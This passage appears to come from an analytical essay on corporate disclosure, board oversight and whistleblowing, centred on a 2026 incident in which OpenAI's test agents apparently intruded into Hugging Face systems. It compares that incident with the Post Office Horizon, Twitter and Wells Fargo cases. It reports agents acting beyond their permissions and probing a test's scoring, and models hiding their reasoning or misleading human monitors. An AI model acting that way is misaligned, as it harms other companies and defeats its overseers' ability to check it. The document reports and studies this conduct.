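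- The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.
- METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate.

The researchers also had to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

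Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on the labs for continued access. METR partly concedes this, writing that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions.

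The critics are right about the terms, but OpenAI did make concessions. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, and on the last visit it gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they had complained of gaps. METR's findings about the agents are probably the best available.

The larger limitation is that the investigation did not examine people, so it cannot show when OpenAI's staff, executives or directors knew anything. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* makes this point about Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who cited METR's work in a September 9 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hawley claimed that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue.

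OpenAI's chronology supports him if "OpenAI" means the on-call staff on June 27. If it means the company's leaders, they were unaware of the message board's importance in early July, according to the same chronology. Nobody outside the company has checked either part of the chronology.

### When the Safety and Security Committee heard

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) also wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley. He asked when the SSC "was informed about these breaches" and what part it had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with outside auditors. He also asked whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. He wanted answers by September 24.

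Not For Private Gain asked much the same in September. The critics wanted OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed as the incidents came to light, and what the committee did in response. They suggested that OpenAI answer in its first annual public report on progress toward its mission, which its 2025 agreements with the attorneys general require. That report was due around the end of October 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published it, and neither Blumenthal nor the critics appear to have received a public answer.

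The available evidence gives only a latest possible date for when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was told. On July 24, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's July 21 announcement (2026) contains almost the same sentence, but the company has since updated that page and may have added the sentence later.

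The technical report has dozens of entries that record the agents' actions to the minute, but none that records when the SSC was told. It mentions that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, and describes the committee's role only in general terms.

The missing date of when the committee was told matters for judging the directors. If the committee heard about the agents before July 7, it had a chance to object to restarting the tests, and the June alert was a red flag that it saw and did not act on. If it first heard on July 20, after OpenAI had made the connection, its members had no earlier warning to ignore, but they would have to explain why two months of signs had not reached them and say whether they had ever asked for such reports. If they heard on July 21 or later, they found out after Hugging Face did.

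Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026) reports that the attack involved two models, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had only recently released. The SSC's right to information is clearest before a release, so its papers on GPT-5.6 might help by showing whether anyone mentioned agents reaching the internet without permission. The papers may not mention this, since the agents mostly ran on the other, unreleased model, but that omission would also be worth knowing about.

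OpenAI has been slow to satisfy even lawmakers with more leverage than one senator writing alone. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, sent 16 detailed questions and asked for documents by October 1. OpenAI answered letters that House Democrats had sent in August, but left out the hack log they had requested. Casar called this "deeply concerning", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman again in October, this time about protecting whistleblowers, after the company had fired safety researchers.

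California's attorney general has gone beyond letters and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The state's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). According to the complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the company handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. None of that would show what the SSC knew, because messages to outsiders do not include board papers. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

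The committee, or the foundation board it belongs to, could also publish the date. September 9 was also the day the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners. They thought the timing looked like public relations, but the board gained a member who was not there in July and has no earlier inaction of his own to defend.

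### The reasons for waiting

OpenAI's usual reason was that its investigation was incomplete. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists this two days after the company's announcement about Hugging Face. The same reason seems to explain the month's delay over Medicare, for which OpenAI later apologised to Australia.

Early accounts can be wrong. METR's researchers at first thought a recurring word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of the agents' plans, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Press reports in July described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. A company that publishes quickly will sometimes have to correct itself in public, which will worry its lawyers.

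But the risk of error is a reason to label an account as preliminary, and a victim needs less certainty than the public does. On July 20, OpenAI was only fairly sure that its agents were responsible, and it would be weeks before anyone understood what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI still warned Hugging Face that day, and Hugging Face could use the warning despite those gaps. The Australian government could have used a similar warning, and OpenAI's message to Hugging Face is the best evidence that it knew how to send one.

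Security is a better reason to withhold technical details. OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and test the fixes, and publishing the flaws before they were fixed would have helped other attackers. That justifies a delay in publishing the method of a break-in, but not keeping the break-in from the system's owner or limiting what a board committee can hear in private.

OpenAI gave a different reason in the wiki case. It regarded the incident as another case of misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, similar to others it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases, and said it was working on one. This argument has some merit, because a lab that published every odd thing its agents did in training would make the serious cases hard to find. But the wiki's human moderators were deleting the agents'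 pages by hand in June, and OpenAI could have written to them without an industry standard.

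## When staff tell outsiders what the board has not heard

OpenAI's executives decided most of what outsiders heard from the company about its agents in 2026. An employee who disagrees with such a decision can go to an outsider herself, and the board may then learn of a danger after a regulator or newspaper does. An outsider can also know more than the board even when everyone is following legal advice, as happened at the UK Post Office.

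### The Post Office chairman and the Swift Review

Between 1999 and 2015, 700 sub-postmasters (people who run local post office branches) in Britain were wrongly convicted of theft and fraud because of incorrect data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, according to BBC News' *Ex-Post Office chair denies hiding key Horizon report*. Lucy Neville-Rolfe, the minister responsible for the state-owned Post Office, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that by August 2015 she was worried the advice she was getting was too narrow. She asked the incoming chairman, Tim Parker, to take a fresh look.

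The barrister Jonathan Swift reviewed the matter for Parker and delivered his report on February 8, 2016. He found that bugs in Horizon had caused losses at some branches. He also found that Fujitsu, which supplied the software, could add entries to a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster accepting them, contrary to what Fujitsu and the Post Office had said. He made eight recommendations, including a check on whether the Post Office had charged people with theft without enough evidence.

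According to Parker's evidence in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *3 July 2024* (2024), the general counsel, Jane MacLeod, restricted the report to four copies, all held in her department. Neither the board nor the minister received one. But on March 4, 2016, Parker sent Neville-Rolfe a four-page letter summarising the main findings and the recommendations.

The directors had less in writing. The chief executive's speaking notes for their January meeting mention "a limited number of recommendations", and Parker thought she had also had a table listing them. MacLeod said in a written statement that she briefed the board orally on the findings and told the directors they could ask for the full report. The minutes record no such offer, and Parker couldn't remember one.

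Parker said MacLeod had advised him that the report was legally privileged, meaning that the law protected it from disclosure as confidential legal advice. He took this to mean that he couldn't show it to other directors, although he could not confirm that she had told him so directly. One worry was that if civil servants held a copy, it might have to be released under freedom of information law. That justified care in sharing the report with the minister and the government's representative on the board, but it was a weak reason to keep it from everyone else.

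Swift told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in his statement that the company had instructed him, which suggests that the privilege belonged to the company that the directors were running. The Post Office Scandal Project's *The Swift Review* (2022), an academic critique, concluded that the alleged advice was probably either wrong or given under a conflict of interest. In October 2020 the senior civil servant at the department wrote to Parker that privilege should hardly ever keep relevant information from a company's board.

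In June 2016, with sub-postmasters threatening to sue, a barrister working on the Post Office's defence strongly advised against continuing the follow-up work as part of Parker's review. He recommended redefining it as work for the lawsuit, and Parker said it went ahead on that basis under MacLeod. According to e-mails shown to the inquiry, a solicitor for the company had asked the barrister for reasons Parker should not complete the work himself, referring to his "magic QC seal". Parker said he had not known about the request.

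Until 2019, according to the Post Office Scandal Project, the company defended the lawsuit partly by arguing that secret remote access to Horizon was impossible. A director who had read Swift's report could have objected. Giving it to the other directors would have made an objection more likely but not certain, since Parker had read it.

Parker denies hiding the report and says he had no motive to. MacLeod, the person best placed to contradict him, did not appear at the inquiry. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026) reported her referral in June 2026. A referral is not a finding of misconduct. The public saw the report only after the campaigner Eleanor Shaikh requested it under freedom of information law, according to Post Office Scandal's *Secret 2016 Post Office Chairman’s Report Not Shared With PO Board*.

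The letter to the minister was an authorised briefing and was reasonable to write, but treating the directors as outsiders too was a mistake. Neville-Rolfe could have exposed the gap in the directors' knowledge by asking whether they had read the report.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter's board

Peiter Zatko was Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. He alleged that executives had misled the board about the company's security. For example, he said directors heard that 92 percent of employees' computers had security software, but not that the software had found serious problems on about a third of them. He also claimed that the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, had told him to brief directors orally instead of giving them a detailed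 written account.

Twitter said it had fired Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and called his complaint a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, won permission to use the allegations in court, but he completed the purchase before trial. No court decided whether the board had been misled.

Zatko was a senior executive who attended board meetings, so he had a better chance of correcting a misleading slide than a tester would. He says he began objecting to the board materials before he lost his job. After that, he had little reason to expect the same executives to pass on his corrections. The Wall Street Journal reported that his settlement with Twitter, worth about $7 million, restricted what he could say publicly but allowed him to complain to the government and testify to Congress.

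The Washington Post and CNN published the allegations in August, about seven weeks after he filed them. A confidential complaint can leave directors uninformed for that long or longer, because an agency may not contact the company immediately if it wants to protect its source or its investigation.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. A week later the company called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account.

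OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak. The Information, a technology news site, had reported on September 1 that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused". Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. He denies giving reporters confidential information, and the three researchers deny giving it to anyone outside OpenAI.

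The researchers describe three different explanations for their dismissals:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
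- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which makes the explanation Wang says she received harder to understand. Some of the chats with Greenblatt were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and were set to disappear. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley, but they destroy the evidence that could have cleared the researchers.

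Balesni had been working on a proposal that AI companies should not build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it and removed company secrets before sharing it. If that is right, at least one director knew about the concern, and the conversation with Greenblatt was an authorised briefing. It would have been a leak if he had passed on secret details of Astra's design. Outsiders could easily confuse the two because both could involve the same people and subject.

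On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied being the source of the Astra story and wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with "board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, keep models' reasoning readable and protect open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for written rules on how staff may work with safety organisations.

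OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't describe the breach. They also said they had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

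thezvi observes that OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's requests whether or not it meant it. The company has since signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, so it did not use the dismissals to abandon outside evaluation, as the researchers had feared. Staff may still be more cautious about what they tell those evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

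It remains unknown what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, whether it has evidence that they gave secrets to Greenblatt, what the wider breach was, and which directors knew about the researchers' outside contacts. OpenAI may have a sound reason for the dismissals that it can't publish, because employment matters are private and the evidence may contain secrets. But it could show that evidence to the SSC, whose members could then say whether it supports the company's account.

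### Tumbler Ridge and the Axios sources

Staff can also want the company to alert outsiders and be overruled. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June because of messages about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted the company to alert Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and banned the account. The company said the messages had not met its standard for calling the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It also said it contacted the police after the shooting.

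The decision looks much worse in hindsight than it may have looked in June. Many people write about violence without planning any, and a company that reported all of them would expose a lot of innocent users to the police. A board can't review every account, but it could decide how strict the standard for reporting should be. Directors could have judged that standard better if they had known that staff wanted to report a user who didn't meet it. It is not publicly known whether any director heard about the disagreement.

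In November 2026 employees took a broader warning to the press. Axios cited more than two dozen sources on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* recounts the claims, including that models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Multiple employees also felt executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

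OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training in order to improve security. Neither company said in its reply what its directors knew.

Two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee. But they are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many saw the models' behaviour first-hand or how many had already told their boards. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from these employees directly. If they testified under oath, Congress could ask each of them what they saw and whom they told.

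### Whom the law protects for telling whom

An employee's legal position depends heavily on whom she tells. The table gives the main rules but omits many exceptions. The last row describes a bill that appears not to have become law.

| Law | Who has protection | Whom they may tell | What about |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Government or law enforcement, a boss, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A suspected violation of law |
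| SB 53's worker provisions | A frontier developer's employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a boss, or another such employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors and former staff | The company's internal channel or a public authority, in either order, and the public in limited circumstances | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
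| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill of 2025 | Employees and contractors | Federal authorities, Congress, or a boss | AI security vulnerabilities and violations, including failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

Neither Californian law protects a report to METR, Redwood Research or a newspaper. After the OpenAI dismissals, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and that the law probably shouldn't protect them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A private group has no public duties, and a company has a fair interest in deciding which private groups see its secrets.

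But Bullock was discussing what the researchers allegedly told outsiders. Korbak says he spent months raising concerns inside OpenAI about losing the ability to monitor models, and believes OpenAI fired him for it. California's SB 53 can protect internal reports. If Korbak could show that his reports met the law's conditions and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons, which would mean describing the breach of trust in court.

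SB 53's conditions are hard to meet. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who finds that a model has read a file on another company's server might not reasonably believe that the risk is that large. She could still rely on the older section of the Labor Code if she had good reason to think the intrusion broke the law, though computer crime statutes are hard to apply to an intrusion that no human intended.

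The European directive gives more protection to someone who goes public. It can protect her if she has reported to an authority that did not take appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A tester employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it to challenge her dismissal there.

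US securities law gives some employees a reason to report outside the company early. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report securities fraud internally, but mainly at listed companies. Federal law also lets employees give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, so a company cannot block such a report just because it contains trade secrets.

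A federal law could override the state protections. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. He said it would have overridden most of the major state AI laws, including California's rules on safety plans and incident reports. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. Congress could protect SB 53's worker provisions by explicitly exempting them from any federal override.

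### The case for going outside first

The argument for telling a regulator before the board is strongest when outsiders are already in danger:

1. Some failures at an AI lab will seriously harm outsiders unless somebody with authority acts soon.
2. A warning inside the company has to pass through people who may have reasons to soften or stop it.
3. The board may therefore hear it late, hear a milder version or never hear it.
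4. A regulator doesn't depend on those people for the warning and can demand the original records.
5. An employee who knows of such a failure should therefore tell a regulator without waiting for the board.

The Hugging Face attack supports the first premise, and Challenger, Blue Bell and the Swift Review support the next two. These examples don't show how often the problem occurs.

The fourth premise holds for only some outsiders. California's attorney general can demand records, but METR and journalists can't. Even the attorney general may not get them quickly, as Bonta's dispute with OpenAI shows. While an agent is inside another company's network, an engineer who can shut down the test is much more useful than a state lawyer. The argument therefore supports telling a regulator early, but not telling only a regulator.

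Wiblin makes a different case for outside pressure. He argues that events in AI may move too fast for legislation, but that public criticism can change a company's behaviour even when no official has the power to, because companies fear losing talented staff who decide they are working for "the bad guys". His argument seems right for broad policies, such as how fast to train new models. It is a weaker reason to give incident details to a reporter, who may publish them before anyone has fixed the flaw.

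### The case for telling the company first

The opposing argument also starts with the need to act:

1. Managers and directors can stop a test within hours, while most regulators can't.
2. Colleagues have context that the employee lacks, so they can catch errors before an outsider acts on them.
3. If staff go outside first, the company will let fewer of them see sensitive information.
4. Fewer people will then be able to notice the next danger.
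5. Employees should therefore report inside first and give the company a chance to act.

The first premise depends on the report reaching someone willing to use that power. OpenAI's responders saw no need to use it on June 27. Sutskever's memo about Altman, which contained unchecked secondhand claims, supports the second premise well. A regulator can also check a claim, but usually more slowly.

The third premise describes a choice OpenAI made. It could have responded to its leak with clear rules on which channels and subjects were allowed. In its recent agreement with METR, for example, Anthropic tells employees to share information but excludes model architectures, because it considers them especially likely to leak. A rule like that protects the company's most valuable secrets and lets a safety researcher talk to an evaluator without guessing what is allowed.

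The argument for telling the company first is strongest when the employee can choose a recipient who is not involved. It is poor advice if the only available channel leads to the executive accused of hiding the problem, or if the company has already considered the warning and refused to act, since the employee has then given it a chance to respond.

### What the whistleblowing data show

Research on corporate fraud is the best available test of these arguments, although fraud differs from model safety. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. By its count, employees brought about 17 percent of the cases to light, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. This supports the claim that outsiders need employees' help, because the professionals paid to find fraud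 often missed it.

Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. But 82 percent of the whistleblowers whose names became known were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

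SB 53 offers no such reward, and staff at AI labs can have a lot to lose. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned about AI's dangers, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said this left him with nothing to gain from the company's valuation. The loss makes him more credible, but it also suggests why colleagues with the same worries might wait or speak anonymously.

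The study covers only frauds that became public, so it misses any that an internal report stopped early. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, examines nearly two million internal reports from US listed companies. It found that companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

These findings support giving the company a chance, but they don't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A company that treats its staff well may both receive more reports and break fewer laws. Most of the reports probably concerned everyday matters such as harassment or theft, which a company can fix without delaying its main product. The findings still give a board good reason to worry when its hotline is silent.

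The SEC's figures suggest that few employees go outside first. In its 2017 report on its whistleblower programme, the agency said almost 83 percent of the current and former employees who had received awards had raised their concerns internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew, before going to the SEC. In most of these cases, internal channels had not solved the problem.

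That figure can't show how often internal reporting works, because people whose companies fixed the problem had less reason to go to the SEC. The programme's rules also encourage internal reports. If an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats her report as made on the earlier date, so she can give her company time to respond without losing priority to someone who reports the same fraud in the meantime.

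AI labs could use a similar idea with a much shorter deadline. A tester who finds an ordinary flaw should report it internally and allow a reasonable time for a fix. If a model has entered another company's computer, she should immediately tell whoever can stop the test, and send the same text to the SSC or its equivalent if she can. If nobody acts within a day or so, or if the person responsible tells her to keep quiet, she has good reason to go to the attorney general, preferably after talking to a lawyer. She shouldn't count on the attorney general's office to tell the directors, because it may want to question the company before anyone there knows about her report.

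## How an early partial account shapes later disclosure

A company often has to describe an incident before anyone there understands it, so its first account will have gaps. These gaps would do little harm if the company filled them as it learned more, but the first account can affect what the company looks for afterwards, what it admits, and when.

### How a first account goes wrong

The people who write an early account may not have the facts. Lawyers, press officers and senior executives usually draft public statements, while the staff who know most are busy with the incident. If OpenAI had put out a statement on July 17, 2026, when it still thought of itself as a customer of Hugging Face, it could have described itself in good faith as a possible victim.

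The first account also makes later corrections harder. An executive who has told the board that a problem is small must admit a mistake to call it large, and colleagues who prepare the next report will often start from the same estimate. Lawyers may resist a correction because opponents can quote it. The Post Office maintained its denials about Horizon in court for years after the Swift Review had contradicted them.

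Sometimes an outsider forces a company to respond at a time it didn't choose, as reporters did with OpenAI's German wiki incident and Google's Gemini test. The company may then have only hours to answer, and it has a reason to confirm only what the reporter already knows. If the reporter asks about a break-in, for example, the company will confirm it but probably won't mention odd messages that staff saw two months earlier.

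Someone inside the company may instead judge the matter too minor to report. That person usually decides early and with little information. The people above them then hear nothing, so they have no account to correct.

### Why silence should fail

The economic theory of when a speaker can hide bad news by staying silent goes back to articles that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. If everyone knows that the speaker has the information and can prove it at no cost, silence doesn't work, because listeners assume the worst.

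*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes by Smith, uses students' grades to explain what economists call unravelling, in which disclosure by some people leads others to disclose. Grades run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. Employers will guess that a silent student has the average grade of the rest, 2.9, so every student between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their grade. Once they do, the average among the silent students drops to 2.45, and those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until even the weakest students gain nothing from staying silent.

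If voluntary disclosure worked perfectly at AI labs, nobody would need subpoenas to get information from them. Outsiders would assume the worst about a lab that said nothing about its agents, so every lab with something better to report would disclose it.

### How possible ignorance protects a silent company

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price. One of his answers was that investors do not know whether a manager has any news. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without investors knowing that he is withholding it.

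A simple case shows how much this helps. Let the quality of the news be a number between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent), with every value equally likely. The speaker knows the news with probability p. An informed speaker discloses anything above some threshold t and keeps quiet about anything below it. Listeners who hear nothing could be facing either of two groups:

- Uninformed speakers, a share 1 − p of the total, whose news averages 1/2.
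- Informed speakers who are hiding something, a share pt of the total, whose news averages t/2.

The listeners' best guess is the average across both groups:

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A speaker whose news is exactly t gains nothing by speaking or by keeping quiet, so this guess must equal t. Multiplying out gives

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

| Chance that the speaker knows (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of silences that hide bad news |
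|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

A speaker whose news has a value of 0.3 keeps quiet if listeners think she is 50 percent likely to know it, because they will take her silence to mean 0.41. If they think she is 90 percent likely to know, they would take her silence to mean 0.24, so she does better by telling them.

At an AI lab, the speaker is whoever decides what the company discloses. If outsiders believe the chief executive may not have heard about an incident, the company can stay silent without their assuming the worst. Once an e-mail shows that he did know, the probability p that he was informed is 1, and outsiders can assume the worst. An engineer's log from May is weaker evidence, since it proves only that somebody at the company had the facts. This is one reason it matters who at OpenAI understood the agents' messages, and when.

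In this model, a speaker gains no advantage from really being uninformed. Listeners mark down every silence, including honest ones, and the speaker's average rating is 0.5 whatever the probability p that she is informed. She gains an advantage when she knows more than listeners think. If she always knows, but listeners give her only an even chance of knowing, her average rating is about 0.59. Honest companies are worse off as a result, because an uninformed speaker's news is worth 0.5 on average, but listeners who think she had an even chance of knowing rate her at 0.41. A lab whose leaders really didn't know therefore has good reason to publish evidence of what they knew and when.

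Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, described how investors can tell that a company has been withholding information. If investors learn some bad news on their own and the company then reveals that things are not as bad as they fear, the company must already have had that information. Similarly, a lab that answers a reporter within an hour with a detailed chronology probably wrote it before that day.

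### What the model leaves out

The speaker in Dye's model either tells the whole truth or says nothing. Most early accounts are true but leave out the worst part. The model also treats the company as one person, but a lab's engineers, executives and directors each know different things.

Disclosure can also be costly. Smith describes a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost, c. If news is spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), even a speaker whom everyone knows to be informed will stay silent about anything below 2c, so a cost of 0.1 would hide the worst fifth of the news. Smith thinks costs are the likelier explanation for silence when managers obviously have the information. This explanation fits a lab waiting for a fix to a software flaw, which would still have a reason to stay silent even if there were proof that its leaders knew about the flaw.

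The speaker in the model cares only about the immediate reaction. Smith notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits.

The basic model also doesn't cover timing. *Not Only What But also When* adds timing and predicts that managers who care more about the short-term share price are more likely to disclose early, for instance before their company issues new shares. Anthropic disclosed its test breaches less than three months before it filed for a stock market listing, which fits the prediction. But OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face is at least as good an explanation for the timing.

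### What First American's executives did not know

First American Financial provides title insurance and closing services for American property sales. On the morning of May 24, 2019, a journalist told the company that one of its applications had exposed more than 800 million document images, some containing Social Security numbers. The company issued a statement that evening and filed a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) four days later. The SEC (2021) found that the senior executives responsible for the statement and the report did not know that the company's security staff had discovered the flaw months earlier and had failed to fix it.

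The details come from the SEC's order, as summarised in Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Charges Issuer for Inadequate Cybersecurity Disclosure Controls* (2021). Anyone with a link to one document could open other people's documents by changing digits in the web address. Security staff described the problem in a report on January 11, 2019, and rated it medium risk. Someone then entered it in the tracking system as low risk, apparently by mistake, which gave the company 90 days to fix it instead of 45.

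Counting from the date of the report, the deadline was February 25 under the correct rating and April 11 under the wrong one. The flaw was still there on May 24, six weeks after the later deadline, so the data entry mistake explains only part of the failure.

The chief information officer and the chief information security officer learned about the January report shortly after the journalist got in touch. Over the next four days they attended many meetings with the executives preparing the company's disclosures, but did not mention the report. The filing stated that there was "no preliminary indication of large-scale unauthorized access to customer information." That may well have been true, but investors would probably have thought less of the company if they had known it had received a warning four months earlier.

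The journalist forced the timing of the statement, and the people who wrote it lacked the facts. It is unclear why the two officers kept quiet. They may have been protecting themselves or their staff, or they may have assumed that the others already knew. Before approving the filing, the executives could have asked the obvious question of whether anyone at the company had known about the flaw, which two people in those meetings could have answered.

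The executives' ignorance did not excuse First American, which the SEC charged with failing to maintain the procedures that would have informed them. The company paid $487,616 without admitting or denying the findings. New York's financial regulator later collected another $1 million under its own cybersecurity rules, according to Insurance Journal (2023). These are small sums for a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue, so the case shows more about what the SEC expects than about what will deter violations.

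### Why Wells Fargo's board believed 230

Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not authorised. The bank's independent directors investigated with the help of a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. They published the results as the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

In May 2015 the City Attorney of Los Angeles sued the bank. The chair of the board's risk committee asked managers to explain the allegations and the wider context. The chief executive, John Stumpf, told the people drafting the presentation to include the number and percentage of employees the bank had dismissed for sales violations. A revised draft said that about 1 percent of employees in the regional bank had been dismissed for this in 2013 and 2014.

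The figure was removed during a conference call between the retail division, the Community Bank, and the legal team. All the participants whom investigators interviewed said they could not remember why. Judging by the emails, it was most likely removed because the division's risk officer, backed by its head, Carrie Tolstedt, had argued that it was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended the figure. His group had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014.

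At the meeting on May 19, the committee heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people, about 9 percent of the two-year total of 2,522. The number came from one investigation, which began in Southern California and looked for suspects using a cut-off of 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers within three months. Several directors left with the impression that there had been 200 to 300 dismissals, mostly in Southern California.

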